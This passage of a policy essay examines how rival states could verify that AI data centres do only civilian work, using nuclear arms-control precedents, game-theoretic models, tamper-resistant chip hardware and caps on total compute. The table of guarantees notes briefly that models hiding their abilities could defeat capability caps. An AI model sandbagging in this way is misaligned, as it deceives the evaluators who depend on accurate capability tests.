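Even a rival that is certain of a violation may be unable to convince anyone else. If the penalty for being exposed depends on sanctions by other countries, those countries have to believe the accusation. *Calling Out Cheaters*, a cryptography paper, addresses a small version of this problem. In the protocols it proposes, a party that detects cheating also obtains a certificate it can publish to persuade others. Signed tap records could serve a similar purpose at the example site if they showed that the host had submitted a false file. They would not help if the file was genuine and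 the dispute was about what a customer did with the output.

### What inspectors learn besides compliance

Even an honest host has reasons to limit the checks. Coe and Vaynman model a bargain between a state that might arm in secret and a state that watches it. The watching state can respond to what it sees with sanctions, an arms build-up or war.

Let $\tau$ be the probability that monitoring detects secret arming. Cheating is unattractive only if $\tau$ reaches some minimum, $\tau_{\min}$. More access raises $\tau$, but it also shows inspectors things that have nothing to do with the agreement, such as how to attack a base. Beyond some level, $\tau_{\max}$, the watching state would gain more by exploiting this knowledge than by keeping its side of the bargain. When spying and satellites alone are not good enough, an agreement is possible only if

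$$\tau_{\min} \le \tau_{\max}$$

If access revealed nothing of military value, the upper limit would disappear. Coe and Vaynman prove that, in their model, some agreement would then always be possible and monitoring would never have to be perfect.

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War shows what can happen when the two requirements conflict. Inspectors looking for weapons of mass destruction needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had concealed the programmes. That office also guarded Saddam, whom the United States was trying to have overthrown, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing visits to the palaces and the office. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. In the belief calculation, they underestimated how often a state without such weapons would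 refuse access.

The naval and air talks between the world wars are closer to the problem with AI. Battleships took years to build in shipyards that spies could watch, so the great powers limited them without inspections. But a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Telling civil from military aviation would have required close inspection, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how few war supplies it had. The talks produced no limits on air forces. Vaynman and Volpe would expect the same result for a technology that armies and the economy both use, when outsiders cannot easily tell military from civilian use.

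A data centre that serves banks and hospitals holds fewer military secrets than an army base, so the conflict should be milder at the example site. It would not vanish, because a rival that learned which machines run the country's payments, and how often they fail, could use that knowledge in a cyberattack.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran offers a possible model. It gave inspectors wide access to reactors and centrifuge plants but did not provide for monitoring at the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for bombs. Coe and Vaynman defend this division because Iran might have found more intrusive monitoring too dangerous to accept. A scheme that certified only civilian data centres would likewise leave military sites unmonitored. It would also tend to certify the sites where a rival least expected military work, and where a certificate would therefore change its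 mind least.

A third party could in principle see everything and report only whether the host had complied. Both sides would have to trust it to report violations and to keep the other side's spies out. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026) argues that countries without leading AI companies suit this role, because they have no laboratories to protect and less use for stolen methods. It proposes Australia, but concedes that Beijing would be unlikely to see an American ally as neutral.

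### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered the United States three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests. The United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The two governments also disagreed about procedures and wording, and they never reached an agreement on inspections. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which would have required them.

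Daley uses this episode to argue that no instrument can determine how much verification is enough. If, for example, there were 100 unexplained tremors a year and one was a test, inspectors who chose sites at random would have a 3 per cent chance of finding it with three visits and a 7 per cent chance with seven. Better seismographs would help inspectors choose sites, but somebody would still have to decide how much doubt to accept.

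People can also use doubt for political ends. A country can muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a test ban stressed how well this might work, while supporters stressed the difficulty of digging the cavity and keeping the operation secret. Both sides had technical arguments, but neither side's standard of proof followed from the science.

Daley expects AI to make this worse. His central claim, published in August 2026, is that familiar verification problems compound one another, so that progress on one can make another worse. His test case is an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. A jointly run secretariat would receive narrow, tamper-evident records of chip use, compare them with chip inventories, and request access to a site if it found a discrepancy.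 Unlike a cap, the agreement would let both countries continue developing AI while giving each warning of what the other was doing.

Better monitoring can make agreement harder. Suppose that, under such an agreement, one side buys better software for analysing the other's reports. It can now detect more violations, but it can also infer more about the other side's laboratories and military readiness, so the other side restricts its data. That creates more doubt about compliance, and opponents of the agreement at home use this doubt to demand stricter proof. Stricter proof requires more access, which increases the fear of spying again.

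Daley does not show that the cycle must end in failure, and he offers ways to slow it. The most important way is what he calls filterability. A monitoring system should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected side should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. He also wants the countries to test possible evasions together before their positions harden. A group of scientific experts spent two decades on such work for the nuclear test ban, which is far too long for AI.

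Filtering would probably be harder for a civilian-use certificate than for Daley's agreement. The secretariat in his example needs to know whether a run exceeded a numerical limit, but a rival checking whether a run was civilian has to ask about customers, contracts and data, which are among the things the host most wants to protect.

### The case for confidential checks

Designers of confidential verification reply that a check need not reveal what it examines. In Cankaya's design, for example, the host can confirm that only hashes and short verdicts leave the building, so the rival can examine more records without learning more secrets. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, $\tau$ rises while the military value of access stays roughly the same.

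The Cold War provides a precedent. The first American proposal for verifying the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles would have let inspectors go almost anywhere at any time. Both sides came to see this as a threat to their own secrets, so they settled on more limited inspections. These included a sensor at one missile factory that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

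Baker is optimistic for similar reasons. Almost every state has disclosed where its nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Baker looked at the strongest inspection system for each of three kinds of nuclear treaty and found no known major failure, although there were few known attempts at serious cheating. These systems all grew out of weaker ones, which suggests that rivals could begin with a limited scheme for AI chips and extend it as they gained confidence.

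These replies address the fear of spying better than they do the rival's doubts. *If you can't trust then verify* says that cheating becomes almost impossible to hide after ten thousand clean checks in a day, which limit it to about 0.03 per cent of traffic. But at a site with 5 million requests a day, that would still allow 1,500 requests, enough for a small planning staff. The missile sensor's task was also easier, because the two governments had already agreed which missiles to ban and the sensor could recognise them by their physical features.

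In *Trust, but P(verify)*, which applies nuclear experience to AI verification, Panda and McKeon (2026) complain that AI researchers often confuse two kinds of nuclear verification. Safeguards inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that a country's civilian nuclear programme stays civilian. Arms control verification lets the parties to an agreement check each other's weapons or tests under rules they have negotiated. A civilian-use certificate has the same aim as safeguards, but in the example it is used between rivals, as in arms control. This combination is awkward because the agency can send inspectors on behalf of many states, while the rival would be checking an opponent on its own behalf.

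The first lesson from nuclear verification is to avoid worst-case thinking. The safeguards system aims to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" of material in time to respond, not to notice every missing gram. The rival could likewise ask how much hidden military computing would alter the balance between the two countries, and how soon it would need to know. Requiring a military share of exactly zero invites the kind of argument that opponents of the test ban made about tests hidden in underground cavities. But the rival would need to define a significant quantity of computing, and for some uses, such as finding flaws in software, that quantity may be uncomfortably small.

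Panda and McKeon also call definitions and mechanics tedious but critical, and recommend doing the technical work before a political opening appears. In their view, politics at home and abroad, more than a lack of instruments, has been the main obstacle to strong nuclear verification.

### Civilian today, military tomorrow

Even a flawless certificate would not prevent the host from later using the chips for war. The rival might know that the example site had served only civilian customers for 90 days, but if the two countries went to war the next day, the host could use all 10,000 chips for its army. The certificate would still be true.

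A data centre can switch from civilian to military work by loading a different model file, whereas an airliner factory in the 1930s needed new tools and designs before it could build bombers. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 400 gigabytes, which a connection carrying 10 gigabytes a second could deliver in 40 seconds. Getting it running well across the site would take longer, perhaps hours or days. A general model that already serves the banks might not need replacing at all.

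Repeated checks are the simplest protection. If the rival checks the site continuously, it can treat any end to the host's cooperation as a warning. The value of that warning depends on what the rival can do in the time it gains. Daley notes that detecting a forbidden training run only after somebody has copied the finished model provides information but no warning. Switching the site from civilian use could be faster still. Aarne and Petrie accept that a host could end verification at any moment, but they think the arrangement can hold if both sides want it and each can respond in kind.

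They call the unused potential a "compute overhang". Under an agreement that relies on verification alone, each side keeps large numbers of unrestricted chips that it could immediately switch to forbidden work. If the agreement broke down, the race that followed could be very fast. With civilian-use certificates, the overhang would include every chip in the civilian economy.

FlexHEG devices could go further and bind the host for a limited time, because they lock unless both governments sign new rules before the old ones expire. In early versions, a set of rules might last only a month. During that time, the chips would run only workloads the rules allowed, even in a war, provided nobody could break the enclosure or its software.

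This protects the rival by giving it a hold over the host's economy. In a crisis, the rival could refuse to sign and wait for the host's banks and hospitals to lose their computing. The designers could let one government extend the old rules alone, but then the host could keep using them after agreeing to stricter ones. Aarne and Petrie suggest that expired devices could fall back on a basic set of rules that allows most ordinary uses. They consider this technically very challenging for early versions, and an army could probably use whatever the basic rules allowed.

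Binding rules also raise the stakes of a technical failure. A host that found a flaw in the devices could free its own chips while its rival's remained locked. Aarne and Petrie examine this risk in a simple model of two equal powers that have agreed on limits to AI development. Neither gains by breaking the agreement first if

$$U(W) \times (1 - P(\text{doom})) \times P(W \mid D) < 1$$

Here $U(W)$ is the value of winning the race, on a scale where continued cooperation is worth 1. $P(\text{doom})$ is the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe for both, and $P(W \mid D)$ is the chance that the first side to defect wins. If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, the agreement is stable as long as the first defector's chance of winning is below 74 per cent. If winning is worth 2, the limit drops to 56 per cent.

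Fast detection keeps that chance close to 50 per cent when the two sides are equal. This assumption matters a great deal for conversion, because a host with three times as many civilian chips as its rival might be likely to win even if the rival notices the conversion immediately. A certificate of civilian use does not reduce the host's advantage in chips.

### Limiting what conversion could achieve

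A cap on each country's total computing power would directly limit what the host's army could gain by taking over every civilian chip, so the rival would not have to ask what any job was for. Governments could enforce it by tracking chips from the factories, without special hardware in each one.

This would harm the civilian economy. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the interwar years, when the powers could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles to keep armies from mechanising. Such a ban would have been easy to check, since nobody would have had to tell civilian lorries from army transport, but civilians would have had to give up their lorries too. A cap on AI chips could be less drastic, though the tighter it was, the more it would harm banks, hospitals and everyone else.

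Hidden sites limit how low a cap can usefully go. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that governments could find most data centres down to a size of about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tried to conceal them. If a state did try, its rivals could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. A hidden site of 100,000 would add a tenth to the state's capacity under a cap of 1 million chips, but would double it under a cap of 100,000.

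Aarne and Petrie treat such caps as one of several balance-of-power guarantees meant to stop AI from sharply shifting power between major states. The table lists the main options.

| Guarantee | How states could check or enforce it | What could still upset the balance |
|---|---|---|
| Caps on model size, training data or operations | FlexHEG devices | Better algorithms get more from the same inputs |
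| Cap on total data-centre compute | Chip tracking | Better algorithms, hidden sites |
| Caps on what models can do | Tests of each model, with FlexHEG devices | Models that hide their abilities, wider use by the state with more chips |
| Shared access to leading models | Mostly political pressure, with FlexHEG devices to protect the models | A state with more chips can use the same model more |
| Mutual veto over AI development | Operating licences for chips | A state that finds a way around the licences |
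| One joint international project | FlexHEG devices to check that no other project exists | A secret project outside it |
| Limits on the size of armed forces | Ordinary arms control | Cyberattacks and better planning, which need no new weapons |

None of these guarantees requires anyone to separate civilian from military computing, which is their main advantage over a certificate. But the state that is ahead would have to concede much more, giving up part of its lead or sharing it in return for a promise of stability. Aarne and Petrie call the guarantees a big ask and relatively speculative.

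They expect a leading state to prefer a narrower promise, which they call a sovereignty guarantee. The state would keep developing AI but promise not to build technology that could defeat other countries' nuclear deterrents, or not to deploy powerful new offensive weapons. A civilian-use certificate could support this promise by showing that certain sites were not working on those weapons. The weaker state has reason to hesitate, because by the time somebody invents a weapon that the promise does not cover, the leader may be so far ahead that the weaker state has little left to bargain with.

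### When civilian use is the problem

Some rivals would fear the site even if it never did military work. A country whose AI speeds up its research, industry and software can afford a stronger military later, and it may also learn to build better AI. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP) in the United States takes this view of the competition with China. It argues that governments make a category error when they treat AI as a class of weapons to count and cap, because AI is a general-purpose capability and the contest is over chips, factories, talent and energy.

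Verification could still be useful. A rival may have a specific fear, such as that the host is secretly preparing an AI-guided first strike, and evidence about particular sites and projects could reduce it. An exporter may want to know only whether a foreign army is using its chips this year. In such cases, a certificate that military programmes would rarely obtain could be worth having.

A certificate would do much less for a rival that fears falling permanently behind. Daley makes the same point about his own proposal from the leader's side, arguing that if a large enough lead in AI would bring a decisive and lasting advantage, the leader has little reason to accept monitoring that weakens its lead. The rival would welcome the warning, but it needs the gap to stop growing, and proof that the example site's 10,000 chips are all busy with civilian research would show that the gap is growing.
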